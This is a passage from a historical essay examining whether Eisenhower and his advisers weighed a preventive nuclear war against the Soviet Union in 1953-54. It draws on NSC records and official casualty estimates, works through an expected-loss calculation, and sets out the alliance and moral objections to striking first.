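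These public statements are limited evidence of what Eisenhower was thinking. A president who was seriously considering a surprise attack would have denied it at least as firmly, and the allies needed reassurance in any case. His claim that he would not listen to such proposals was also not quite true, given the briefing in May. The Pittsburgh speech is somewhat better evidence, because in 1950 he was not defending his own government's policy.

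### In private: the memorandum of 8 September 1953

At first, Eisenhower's private remarks on general war were close to his public ones. While listening to the Solarium teams in July 1953, he wrote himself a note in pencil: "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms."

The memorandum he sent to Dulles on 8 September, a few weeks after the Soviet thermonuclear test, is harder to interpret. Dulles had been considering how growing reliance on nuclear weapons would strain the alliance, and had suggested "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions". In his reply, Eisenhower discussed what the government should explain to the public, and in doing so considered what would follow if the Soviet Union refused to cooperate.

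Eisenhower reasoned that Soviet leaders knew how destructive the new weapons were. If they still refused to make an honest effort at international control, Americans should assume that they were "contemplating their aggressive use". The United States would then have to deter an attack by being ready at every moment to inflict a greater loss on the enemy than the enemy could hope to inflict on it. But if the contest went on indefinitely, the cost would drive the country either to war or "into some form of dictatorial government". In those circumstances, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

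This was preventive war by the ordinary definition, because an enemy who is considering an attack may be years away from making one. Eisenhower's premise, like Anderson's, made it sound closer to self-defence.

However, Eisenhower's reason differed from the military's, whose proposals all relied on the growth of Soviet power. He accepted that deterrence would work against that power, but worried about what an endless effort to maintain deterrence would do to the United States. In Pittsburgh he had attributed much the same thought to other people and rejected their conclusion, but now he had written it down as a question he might have to answer himself.

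But the question would arise only if the Soviet Union refused control of the weapons, the arms race continued without limit, and its cost became unbearable. If the United States found a deterrent it could afford indefinitely, the last condition would not be met, and the duty to consider war would never arise. Even if all three conditions were met, Eisenhower had committed himself only to considering war.

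His advisers seem to have read it as an argument about long-term policy. The next day Dulles told Robert Bowie, Nitze's successor at the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, that in the president's view, if the Soviet Union rejected a fair American offer, the United States would have to draw its own conclusions and make its own plans. Cutler, who took a similar lesson, wrote that continuing the existing policy for a long time would probably break down the free world's economy and its liberties, and "provoke it through frustration into armed conflict". He thought a rejected offer would give the government a chance to adopt a better long-term policy, which is a much less alarming use for a rejection than Russell's.

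Within days of the memorandum, Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each hand over some nuclear material to an international body for peaceful use. He made the proposal publicly in December, with no deadline or threat attached, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations.

### In private: the autumn and winter of 1953

A month after the memorandum, on 7 October, the Council debated a draft of its new basic policy. One group of officials, labelled Side A, wanted the paper to put the Soviet threat first and commit the country to spending whatever security required. Side B wanted it to identify two threats, Soviet power and the damage that defence spending could do to the American economy and way of life.

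According to the National Security Council (1953), Eisenhower asked whether Side A would stick to its position if that meant general mobilisation and tight controls on the economy. He said the position, taken "to the ultimate limit", would lead to "out-and-out regimentation". When Cutler pointed to a sentence in the draft about meeting necessary costs, Eisenhower called it hedging and said Side A should say so if it was prepared to go that far. He later said that the United States "could lick the whole world" if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system.

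Eisenhower was pushing an argument to its conclusion so that its supporters would have to accept the conclusion or give up the argument. Nobody in the room took this as a proposal to adopt Hitler's system. The conclusion he described, dictatorship, was also one of the two outcomes in his September memorandum. Since he argued this way with these officials about this subject, he may have been doing the same with the other outcome, war.

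At the same meeting, Eisenhower said he did not think that anyone present considered the cost of winning a global war against the Soviet Union "a cost too high to pay". He appears to have meant that money should not stop the United States from winning a war if one came, though out of context the remark could suggest enthusiasm for fighting. The Council was discussing whether to put defence above a balanced budget, and he went straight on to doubt that the country could sustain an adequate defence for long without drastically changing its way of life.

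Eisenhower's position on spending is more informative than either remark. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey told the Council that it should spend more if it expected a Soviet attack within a year, or thought that "we might be compelled to attack the Soviet Union", and less if it expected the threat to last a very long time. A president inclined towards an early war had good reason to spend more, but Eisenhower leaned towards Humphrey's view of the long run. He said the public would make large sacrifices for a year or two, or perhaps three, but that "no eloquence" would persuade it to do so indefinitely. He also complained about a plan inherited from the Truman administration that called for roughly $20 billion more.

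He was less willing to rule out force in a written policy. During the drafting of the new policy, the State Department wanted a paragraph flatly banning aggressive military action against Soviet bloc territory, and Eisenhower said he would personally prefer to see it removed. He may have wanted to keep the option of war, or to stay free to use force in a smaller crisis, since the ban would have covered far more than an attack on Moscow.

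At the end of the year Eisenhower was worrying about surprise attacks again. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* summarises a memorandum of 31 December to C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, in which he asked what would happen to the American strategic position if all atomic weapons disappeared. He acknowledged that the United States was ahead in these weapons, but warned that its lead alone should not determine policy. He was particularly concerned that they favoured a country willing to launch a surprise attack. Since the United States was the stronger nuclear power, this concern makes more sense if he assumed it would be the victim of such an attack than if he meant to launch one.

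### In private: the Council meetings of 1954

The Council's formal war planning rested on the same assumption. In March 1954 the Council considered a paper on American objectives in a war with the Soviet bloc. According to the State Department record, Cutler said the paper was only meant to replace an older statement of objectives for a war "forced upon us by the Soviet Union".

The Council met on 23 June to discuss disarmament, and Radford attended as chairman of the Joint Chiefs (National Security Council, 1954). The Cipher Brief (2016) quotes the official notes, in which Eisenhower said that if he knew of any way to make certain that atomic weapons would be abolished, he would be "the very first to endorse it", whether or not there was general disarmament. But he could see no way to secure such an agreement. He was therefore willing, at least in principle, to give up the American lead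 altogether, when the Joint Chiefs were asking him to press Western demands while it lasted.

The next day, by historians' accounts, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should now prepare to fight the Soviet Union. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy*, a volume of official records, places the memorandum of this discussion directly after the Joint Chiefs' memorandum of 23 June. The National Security Council (1954) had circulated a study as the basis for the meeting, with guidelines for applying its existing policy to security programmes in fiscal year 1956. So he asked this during a discussion of what to fund and prepare for over the following two years, at a meeting that had not been called to decide on a war.

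Getting ready to fight is also vaguer than the idea in the September memorandum. It could mean choosing a date and attacking, or it could equally mean mobilising the economy and the armed forces in case the Soviet Union started a war, a drastic step that would have reversed Eisenhower's whole approach to spending.

### Temptation, or a test of other people's arguments?

The case that Eisenhower was tempted relies mainly on the September memorandum. He was writing privately to his secretary of state, so he did not need to reassure reporters or allies, and he used the word "duty", which would be an odd way to describe an option he found absurd. Over the following months, he resisted a written ban on using force and let the Advance Study Group make its case without rebuking it. Nine months after the memorandum, he reportedly raised the possibility of fighting again. If he thought the idea ridiculous,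 as he told the press, he had several opportunities to say so to his own officials.

On the other reading, Eisenhower raised the extreme option to show his advisers where their arguments led. The October meeting is good evidence for this, because he raised regimentation there for the same purpose. The question he reportedly asked in June, whether the Chiefs wanted to prepare for war, also fits, since it would have been a natural way to find out how far they meant to go after their urgent memorandum of the day before.

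This second reading fits the September exchange less well. Dulles had suggested relaxing tensions, so Eisenhower was not answering an advocate of war. He also did not end by calling the conclusion unacceptable, as people usually do when they reduce an argument to absurdity.

Eisenhower most likely meant the memorandum as a warning. He seems to have believed that a country that stayed fully mobilised for decades might end up starting a war or losing its freedom, and he wanted to avoid that position. This would explain why he followed the memorandum with a proposal for cooperation and a demand for cheaper defence, neither of which is a sensible way to prepare for an attack. It also explains the word "duty", because the warning would have been empty if he had thought the choice would be easy.

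The June question is more uncertain. The Council's memoranda of discussion are officials' summaries, mostly in the third person, so a sincere question and a sarcastic one can look the same in them. No document from these months can show what Eisenhower would have done if deterrence had proved unaffordable, because he never came to believe that it had.

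## Could a first strike have succeeded, and at what cost?

Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that a preventive war could not be quick. His government had studies against which to test this military prediction. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. To spare American cities, an American first strike would have had to destroy almost every Soviet bomber or bomb within hours. Even then, the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe, and the Soviet Union could have rebuilt its forces later.

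The main official studies of 1949 to 1957 did not deal with preventive war. They generally assumed that the Soviet Union would start the fighting, so they may understate how effective an American surprise attack would have been. But the two main studies of American bombing also assumed that the bombers would reach their targets, which makes an attack look more effective.

### What the bombs of 1949 could do

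In May 1949, a committee of six officers, two from each service, told the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the Air Force led the committee. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the first phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which Strategic Air Command would attack 70 urban areas over about 30 days. The committee assumed that every bomb in the plan would arrive on target, because the Joint Chiefs were having the chances of delivery studied separately.

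On that assumption, the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity but could recover it unless the United States kept bombing. The committee did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or to lose control of its people. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, slowing only later as fuel and equipment ran short. The committee also expected the Soviet Union to retaliate with whatever weapons of mass destruction it had.

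These officers called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". But they saw it as the opening of a long war that other forces would have to finish. A first strike in 1950 would have carried little risk for American cities, since the Soviet Union had only begun to build an arsenal. However, it would not have won the war, which was the practical objection that Nitze's group raised in NSC 68.

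### What the arsenal of 1955 could do

By March 1954, when Strategic Air Command briefed officers from the other services on its plans, it was preparing a much heavier and faster attack. David Alan Rosenberg and W. B. Moore published a record of the briefing, "Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours", in the winter 1981–82 issue of *International Security*. The title quotes a naval officer's impression of what the attack would leave of the Soviet Union. A first strike needed that speed, because a 30-day campaign would have given surviving Soviet bombers weeks to take off. But the phrase describes what the command hoped to do, so it can't be used to estimate how many Soviet bombers would still have been able to fly afterwards.

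The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which analysed war plans for the Joint Chiefs, tried to measure this the following year. It studied all the atomic attacks that American commanders planned to make if war came in July 1955. The Joint Chiefs did not want the group to consider whether the plans were feasible, so it assumed that every weapon would reach its release point, according to *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*. The spokesman who gave the briefing to Admiral Radford called this the study's most unrealistic assumption.

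The group expected 77 million casualties in the Soviet bloc, 60 million of them deaths. Bombers would attack 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill between 75 and 84 percent of the people in them. Soviet industry would practically cease to exist and would not recover significantly for at least a year. The Harmon committee had been confident that the Soviet Union would not surrender, but nobody had studied losses on this scale. The group consulted Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who asked eight other social scientists and psychologists. They found no basis for estimating how such losses would affect the Soviet will to fight.

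So the United States could now destroy the Soviet Union as an industrial country, but it still could not count on destroying the Soviet air force. American plans covered 645 airfields but left out about 320 emergency ones, and the group thought that at least 240 of these would escape both bombs and dangerous fallout. It estimated that the Soviets had about 1,530 medium bombers, 3,570 light bombers and 284 atomic weapons, although the number of weapons could have been from 190 to 426.

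The Soviet Union had more than five medium bombers for every bomb, so a first strike could have destroyed four-fifths of the bombers and still left enough to carry the entire stockpile. If only 5 percent of all the aircraft survived, which the group thought improbably low, they could carry 75 weapons to the United States as soon as a few bases were working again. They could also carry 85 percent of the remaining weapons to American bases overseas and to American allies.

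The alternative was to destroy the bombs themselves. The plans aimed 25 weapons, 15 of them thermonuclear, at the Soviet atomic industry. The group expected this to stop production for a year if American intelligence had found all the important plants. But destroying a plant would not destroy the bombs that had already left it, and the figure of 75 weapons assumes that those bombs survived and that Soviet crews could load them.

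### Would surprise have solved the problem?

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group gave three reasons for doubting that the offensive would neutralise Soviet atomic forces. American bombs might well fall after Soviet bombers had left. The plans missed some airfields and assigned others weapons too small to destroy them. American intelligence was too incomplete to show what would remain.

The best military argument for a preventive war is that it could have removed the first of these doubts. The group said that timing was "of vital importance", because an American offensive that came after the Soviet bombers had taken off might achieve little. More bombs and better aim would have reduced the second doubt. The third would have remained however many weapons the United States built, because crews could not bomb airfields or weapons stores that had not been found. American leaders would have learned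 how good their intelligence was only after they had attacked.

The attack would also have been hard to keep secret. The group said Allied air forces needed to be on alert before the fighting began, with detailed plans and atomic weapons ready. These preparations would have been visible in several countries and might have provoked the Soviet attack they were meant to prevent.

The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarizes an NSC study of November 1954, in which a subcommittee imagined a Soviet attack on the United States in mid-1957. The subcommittee assumed that Soviet leaders would prefer a war without nuclear weapons, in which they would be less outmatched, but that they would strike first because they expected an American attack and wanted to weaken it. If that was a fair picture of Soviet thinking, serious preparations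 for a preventive war would have made a Soviet pre-emptive attack more likely.

Bombs could also be delivered without aircraft. The Special Evaluation Subcommittee warned the National Security Council that Soviet agents could smuggle in atomic weapons and place them accurately. Bombing airfields would not have destroyed a weapon already in an American city. American intelligence officials later judged that the Soviet Union would probably use smuggling only to supplement bombers, so the threat is weak evidence that a first strike would have failed completely, but it does give reason to doubt that any strike could have prevented all American losses.

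### What would have happened to Europe?

Western Europe would have been in much greater danger than the United States because Soviet light bombers and the Soviet army could reach it. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's figures imply that if 5 percent of Soviet aircraft had survived, they could have carried almost 180 weapons to the allies and overseas bases, more than twice as many as to the United States.

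The group thought Soviet ground forces could break through the main Allied line in Central Europe within one or two months, despite the atomic offensive. Another 100 weapons to use against troops would give the Allies a fair chance of holding for five or six months, but only if they controlled the air and had enough soldiers to make the Soviet army concentrate into good targets. The group doubted that any number of atomic weapons would save the defence if the Soviet Union put its whole ground offensive into Central Europe.

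Control of the air in Europe depended on a fairly small number of Soviet atomic weapons. If Soviet crews delivered 50 on Allied tactical air bases in Central Europe, the Allies would still have a better than even chance of winning the air battle. If they delivered 75, the Allies would probably lose. In Southern Europe, 15 would be enough to make an Allied loss probable.

Destroying Soviet industry would not have stopped the invasion quickly, since the army could fight for four to seven months on the supplies it already had, provided it could still move them to the front. West Germany's refineries and fuel stocks could then have met the army's fuel needs in Europe for a year. The group found no Allied plan to destroy them.

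A first strike would have improved these odds by killing many Soviet airmen and wrecking headquarters before the invasion began. The group could not say by how much, because it had not yet evaluated the effect on Soviet command systems, and it warned that it might have seriously underestimated the combined effect of so many attacks at once. The Soviet army might have fallen apart. But the governments within its reach would have had to risk their countries on its collapse, and the United States needed some of their airfields for the attack.

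Fallout might eventually have stopped the Soviet army, but only by contaminating land where Europeans lived. In a 1956 study that Radford's staff summarised for him, analysts expected Soviet army operations in Europe to come to a virtual halt 14 hours into a nuclear war because much of the ground would be too radioactive to cross.

The group's estimates of Soviet recovery covered only the first year of a war. A country that had lost most of its major cities would have needed much longer than that to become a great power again, but it might have been able to make a few bombs before then. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only four years after the Second World War, which had devastated the country. To prevent a second Soviet atomic programme for good, the United States would have had to occupy an enormous, ruined country, or keep watching it and bomb any new plants.

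### The case that the United States would have suffered lightly

An advocate of striking in 1954 could reasonably argue that the United States itself would suffer only limited damage. A straight line between the Special Evaluation Subcommittee's estimates for 1953 and 1955 gives the Soviet Union about 210 atomic weapons in mid-1954, none of them a deliverable hydrogen bomb. The crews that would have carried them across the Arctic had no combat experience and little practice flying long distances.

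The subcommittee's maximum of 12.5 million American casualties in 1955 assumed a Soviet first strike that achieved complete surprise. The subcommittee told the National Security Council that without surprise the damage would be greatly reduced. In a preventive war, the United States would have had the advantage of surprise, and every fighter and anti-aircraft gun in the country would have been ready for what was left of the Soviet force.

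By a rough calculation, if 75 Soviet bombers had set out for the United States after an American strike, about 35 weapons would have exploded near their targets at the subcommittee's rates of loss and failure for 1955. If casualties were proportional to the number of weapons sent, the maximum would have fallen from 12.5 million for 300 weapons to about 3 million for 75, and perhaps half of those people would have died.

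That would still have been almost four times as many deaths as the United States suffered in the Second World War. But it was a small fraction of the deaths official analysts were predicting for a war around 1960, and someone who was certain that such a war was coming could have thought the losses worth accepting.

The calculation depends heavily on how many Soviet weapons survived. Crews with only 75 bombs would have aimed them at the largest cities, so casualties would not have fallen in proportion to the number of bombs. If a fifth of the medium bombers survived, they could have carried the whole stockpile, and the American strike would have saved lives mainly by depriving the Soviet attack of surprise and organisation. The bombs might also have been more powerful than those in the 1953 estimate. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group assumed that by mid-1955 some Soviet weapons would yield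 a megaton, more than ten times as much as the bombs in that estimate.

A strike in 1954 could therefore have left the United States lightly damaged, but nobody could have promised the president that outcome. The people most likely to suffer from a mistake lived in London, Paris and the cities of West Germany.

### How the answer changed by 1957

Over the next three years, successive official estimates made a first strike look far riskier. A series of NSC subcommittees calculated what a Soviet attack would do to the United States, and from 1955 a permanent Net Evaluation Subcommittee did so every year. Because these studies describe Soviet attacks, they are better evidence of the damage the United States would suffer in a later war than of the damage it would suffer after striking first. But the growth in Soviet weapons increased both.

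| Year of study | Year of imagined attack | Estimated American losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1955 | up to 12.5 million casualties, perhaps half of them deaths |
| 1954 | 1957 | 3.1 to 9.6 million deaths |
| 1955 | – | up to 24 million casualties |
| 1956 | 1959 | casualties of more than 50 percent |
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 to 85 million deaths |

The range for 1954 depended on how high the Soviet bombers flew and whether Americans had evacuated their cities. Arthur Flemming, the director of defence mobilisation, cited the figure for 1955 to his colleagues in June 1956 (National Security Council, 1956).

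The biggest jump came between the studies of 1955 and 1956, and much of it reflected better intelligence. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956), the analysts had roughly quadrupled their estimate of the Soviet stockpile in a year. They now thought the Soviet Union could deliver about 5,000 megatons on the United States, up from 700 in the previous report. The 300 bombs that the 1953 subcommittee had expected for 1955 would have totaled only 24 megatons.

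In the 1956 scenario, a Soviet surprise attack "virtually wiped out" the national government and left almost no labour force. The United States still won in a narrow military sense. After 14 hours the Allies had 80 percent of their warheads left and the Soviet Union had 10 percent. When American forces had warning and were on full alert, fewer people died and the government was more likely to survive, but Soviet bombers still detonated 674 weapons on the United States and the damage was of the same general order.

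The 1957 analysts also found that air defence could save many American lives, but that 46 million Americans would die even with the defences ready, and 85 million in a worse case. These estimates were incomplete. The National Security Council's *Report by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* records that the analysts had not credited the Soviet Union with intercontinental missiles, though they had since received reliable reports that it would have a substantial number by 1960. They had also excluded American bases overseas from the war game.

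Fallout accounted for a growing share of the estimated deaths. For an imagined war in 1962, the subcommittee estimated that 60 million Americans would die within a year, more than half of them from radiation, according to the National Security Archive. Aiming only at military targets would not have prevented such deaths. In the 1957 study, American bombers did not target Soviet cities as such, but fallout and bombs exploding on targets near cities devastated the country.

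Relative strength followed a different course, so people could reasonably disagree about when the American advantage was greatest. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave Eisenhower a timetable of how the balance would shift. According to Condit (1998), *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956*, the panel thought the best period for the United States had not yet begun. It expected the United States to have a very great advantage from about 1956 until 1958, or perhaps a few years longer, and to emerge from a nuclear war in that period "a battered victor". It also thought that, as early as mid-1958, an attack by either side might destroy both.

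In the panel's view, American superiority was still growing when the officers wanted to act in 1954, but the chance to use it without catastrophic losses at home was disappearing. *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President* later quoted the panel's warning that the United States could be in danger of "surprise attack and possible defeat" as early as 1958 if it failed to protect its bombers and improve its warning system.

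The panel recommended studying how to benefit politically and diplomatically from the good years. At a meeting in August 1955, recorded by the National Security Council (1955), Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, explained that this did not mean using the advantage for military purposes. The idea was that Soviet leaders would be more amenable while they knew they were weaker, and Eisenhower took it to mean negotiating from strength. Condit reports that the CIA then found it "difficult to envisage methods" of supporting more aggressive policies during the period, and that no agency proposed any political or diplomatic action to exploit the advantage.

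Forecasts of when the advantage would end also changed again. Between 1950 and 1954 forecasters had kept postponing the date, but now they moved it closer. At the August 1955 meeting a member of the panel said that it might come near the end of 1958 rather than in 1960. Ten months later Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, put the critical time at the end of 1957 or the beginning of 1958, and Flemming thought it might already be imminent. Radford reminded them that the new estimate of Soviet bomb material could be wrong, and that the Soviet Union had to be able to deliver its bombs as well as make them. A government that had planned a war for the last safe moment would have had great trouble identifying it.

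### When would a strike have lowered the expected loss?

The dispute can be put as a small calculation, although no official of the time is known to have written it this way. Let q be the chance that war comes later anyway, and L_later the loss in that war. If the United States waits, its expected loss is q × L_later. Let L_now be the loss from striking, and s the chance that the strike removes the danger for good. If the United States strikes, it suffers L_now for certain. If the strike fails to remove the danger, it still faces the later war, so its total expected loss is L_now + (1 − s) × q × L_later. Striking gives the lower figure only if

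q > L_now / (s × L_later)

Suppose that 10 million Americans would die if the United States struck first, that 80 million would die in a later war, and that the strike had an even chance of removing the danger. Then q must be greater than 10 / (0.5 × 80), or 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but 10 million is close to the worst death toll in the 1954 study, and 80 million is close to the worst in the 1957 study.

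The result depends heavily on L_now. If a strike would kill only 3 million people, a 7.5 percent chance of a later war would justify it. If it would kill 40 million, no chance of war would justify it, because even if the later war were certain, the strike would kill as many people as it could be expected to save. The change in Soviet forces between 1954 and 1957 moved the calculation a long way toward the second case. It also raised L_later, which strengthened the case for striking, but only for someone who acted before L_now rose too.

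Most of the people in the debate were arguing about one of these terms. Von Neumann's quip makes sense only if q is close to one. The Air Force planners of 1953 and the Advance Study Group emphasised L_later, which grew with every Soviet bomb. Kennan's team in Project Solarium thought q was low, and so did Eisenhower when he told his Pittsburgh audience that dictatorships do not last. In 1950 Nitze's group doubted that s was high, because atomic bombing would not finish the war. Eisenhower's remark that war "creates the conditions that beget war" was also about s, since a victory that breeds another war has not removed the danger. His August 1954 description of ruined cities was about L_now.

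The formula leaves out several things that would have made striking less attractive. It assumes that a failed strike would not change the chance of a later war, although the survivors would have had a powerful motive for revenge. It also counts only American deaths. Adding the 60 million deaths that the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group expected in the Soviet bloc to the 10 million American deaths brings the toll of a strike to 70 million. For the later war, we can use the subcommittee's 1958 study, which estimated that 50 million Americans and 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China would die. With s still at one half, q must now exceed 57 percent for a strike to reduce expected deaths, even without counting deaths in Western Europe.

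The formula also omits a harm that waiting could do even without a war. Eisenhower feared that a permanent arms race might end in dictatorship, and if he was right, including that harm would lower the threshold rather than raise it. Ridgway's objection does not fit into the formula at all, because he thought the proposal was wrong whatever the numbers were.

### Why a Soviet promise could not settle the matter

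The Soviet Union could most obviously have lowered q by promising not to use its future strength to attack or threaten the United States. Such a promise is hard to believe even if the people making it are sincere, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Soviet leaders had good reason to offer reassurance in 1954 because they were weaker, but by 1960 they would have been stronger and might have gained by breaking their word. No court or world government could have made them keep it. The leaders who made the promise might also have been replaced by then, since Stalin had died only in March 1953 and his successors were still competing for power.

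The Joint Chiefs reasoned this way about every agreement with Moscow. Condit quotes their advice of early 1956 that, until Soviet conduct changed, agreements should rest on a balance of advantages and not on "implied good will" or trust in written documents. They also wanted any disarmament system to depend on the quality of its inspections. This was sensible, because if a rival gives up part of its future strength and lets others check, they don't have to trust what it says it would have done with that strength.

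But the United States had a commitment problem too. If the Soviet Union had stopped building bombs in 1954, it would have remained vulnerable to a much stronger country, some of whose officers had openly asked for permission to attack it. Moscow would have needed an American promise not to exploit that advantage, and it had no more reason to trust such a promise than Washington had to trust a Soviet one. Both governments could therefore have preferred a lasting limit on Soviet weapons to an arms race or a war and still have been unable to agree on one.

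The commitment problem makes promises unreliable, but that alone does not make war likely. If the United States could still retaliate after a Soviet attack, Soviet leaders in 1960 would have had a strong reason not to attack, whatever they had said in 1954. The declining side also has to compare the danger it fears with the harm it would suffer by fighting now. Soviet promises were no easier to believe in 1957 than in 1954, but by then a war fought to avoid relying on them could have killed tens of millions of Americans.

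## What were the political, legal and moral objections?

Even after a first strike that destroyed every Soviet bomber, the United States would have had to deal with a devastated Soviet Union, allies who had not agreed to the war, and a Congress that had not declared it. Eisenhower and his advisers raised these objections between 1953 and 1958, nearly always in private. Some would have applied even if no Soviet bomb could have reached an American city. Others depended on how much damage the Soviet Union could do, although they sound like matters of principle.

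### What would victory be worth?

On 16 July 1953, after listening to the three Solarium teams, Eisenhower talked about what would follow an American victory. Much of the government was in the room, including Radford, Twining and Ridgway. The main record of his remarks is Cutler's numbered list in the State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Eisenhower said that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one", and that there would be no individual freedom after the next global war. He pointed out that Americans had been reluctant, once a war was over, to do what a proper occupation required, and he asked what the country would do with Russia if it won.

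According to historians, Eisenhower put the same question to senior officers at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, in June 1954, a few weeks after the Advance Study Group had briefed him. He asked them to suppose that they could destroy Moscow, Leningrad and the other centres of Soviet power within a day. They would then have a starving region without governments or communications, stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He wanted them to think about what they would do with it.

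Occupying the Soviet Union might have been harder than the recent American occupations of Japan and western Germany, both of which had become friendly democracies. The Americans in Tokyo had worked through a Japanese government that still functioned. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group expected the offensive planned for 1955 to kill most of the people in the main Soviet cities, which might have left nobody to carry out an occupier's orders. Bombing the weapons plants and leaving would have avoided an occupation, but the survivors could have rebuilt the plants.

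Eisenhower's objection works only for people who believe that a later war can be avoided. He was comparing victory with peace. An officer who expected a war in 1960 would instead compare victory in 1954 with victory or defeat six years later, and a victor in 1960 would also have to decide what to do with Russia.

Eisenhower returned to the subject on 27 July 1954, when President Syngman Rhee of South Korea came to Washington to ask for help in reunifying his country. Eisenhower had asked his press secretary, James Hagerty, to sit in and record the conversation (Hagerty 1954, *Hagerty Diary, July 27, 1954*). When Rhee said that communism would keep conquering unless the free nations stood up to it, Eisenhower answered that Rhee was in effect proposing to destroy Russia. He said an atomic war would ruin civilisation, and the survivors would need "strong dictators over them just to feed the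 people who were left".

In the same reply Eisenhower said that one thing was worse than winning a war, "that's losing it". A year earlier he had said that the one thing worse than losing a war was winning it. He probably meant neither statement literally. Both times he was telling people who wanted to act that they would lose most of what they hoped to protect even if they won.

Cutler's list from July 1953 also includes Eisenhower's warning about a "garrison state". If a government demands more from a free people over a long period than they want to give, he said, it has to use more and more controls, and in the end it loses the liberty it was trying to save. He was describing a danger of a long arms race, not of conquering Russia. On its own, that danger is a reason to end the race early, and Eisenhower followed that reasoning in his September 1953 memorandum to Dulles, when he wondered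 whether the country might have a duty to start a war.

His remarks to Rhee ten months later amount to an answer to that memorandum. If an atomic war would also end in dictatorship, fighting one could not save the country from the dictatorship that endless mobilisation might bring. Eisenhower had a reason to describe war to Rhee in the worst possible terms, because he was trying to stop Rhee from starting one. But even after the Koreans had left, he told Dulles and Hagerty that he could not see how Rhee failed to recognise that a little war in Korea might quickly spread into a global one.

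### Could the United States have kept its allies?

At the Solarium briefing, Eisenhower also said that the United States had to persuade its allies to go along with it, because its forward bases were on their territory. The United States therefore needed their consent for military as well as political reasons.

The most important of these allies was Britain. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, and Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, held talks with Eisenhower in Washington in late June 1954, and Dulles told the Council about them on 1 July. Robert Sprague, a businessman who advised the Council on continental defence, had suggested that the United States could build a very strong defence against atomic attack, match the Soviet Union's conventional forces, or resort to preventive war. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 205th Meeting of the National Security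 Council* (1954), Dulles said none of these options was open to Britain. He said the British could find no answer to the threat of atomic attack, so they felt compelled to promote peaceful coexistence. He thought the other free countries of Western Europe and the free states of Asia widely shared this feeling, and that American policy had to take account of it.

Dulles was describing a fear of destruction, not a moral objection. Britain was within easy reach of Soviet bombers and had only a small atomic programme, so it could neither win a preventive war nor expect to survive one. The Americans might suffer only lightly if they struck in 1954, but the British already faced the kind of losses the Americans expected around 1960. Showing that American cities would be fairly safe could not have won the British over.

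Radford thought the United States paid too much attention to such fears. On 24 November 1954, at a Council meeting on basic policy, he said that over Indochina that spring the United States had in effect given Britain and France "a veto on U.S. actions". He expected the same to happen in North Africa. The Joint Chiefs had warned, with some reason, against deferring to the most cautious ally. An alliance that acts only when every member agrees must wait for its most frightened member, and an opponent can exploit that. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 225th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) also records Wilson's reply that the British and Canadians had not been timid, but had not thought it "smart" to join the French in a war that years of French mistakes had made hopeless.

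Wilson's point applies with more force to a war against the Soviet Union. Allies who refuse to support a war may be cowardly, or they may have seen a real problem with it. In this case, they had recognized that most of the Soviet weapons that survived an American attack would fall on them.

### Why did Dulles reject measures short of war?

The debate in the autumn of 1954 was mainly about a middle course. The Joint Chiefs wanted a more forceful policy while the United States was still ahead, but they did not ask for a preventive war. Dulles suspected that they wanted to tell the Soviet Union to restore freedom to Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else", and on 24 November he asked whether he was right. Without confirming this, Radford replied that he could answer only "in a negative way" and described a French general's worries about Algeria and its neighbours. He had explained earlier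 that the Chiefs could not propose particular actions because these would be diplomatic and economic as well as military.

Dulles objected that forceful measures in Indochina or even China would not stop the growth of Soviet atomic power, which was what everyone feared. He told the Council that this was the only respect in which the United States faced a general decline, and that the Soviet buildup "must be stopped in Russia itself, and this meant action against Russia".

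He developed the argument further on 21 December, when the Council discussed NSC 5440, the draft of a new basic policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 229th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) shows that he began with some sympathy for the Chiefs, because he had called for a more dynamic policy in the 1952 campaign. He then discussed two proposals in turn.

One option was to use strong measures to change the basic character of the Soviet system, which Dulles took to mean overthrowing the communist governments of China and Eastern Europe and detaching those countries from Moscow. He thought this would lead to general war. Even if it succeeded without one, the Soviet Union would have lost its allies but kept all its bombs. The attempt would also "almost certainly" have broken up the Western alliance, because America's allies would never go along with it.

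The other option was to warn Moscow that taking over one more free country, such as Vietnam or Finland, would mean war. Dulles thought this might work. But it too would leave Soviet atomic strength untouched, and it would be disastrous for allied unity. Outside the Middle East, the places it protected would also add little to Soviet power.

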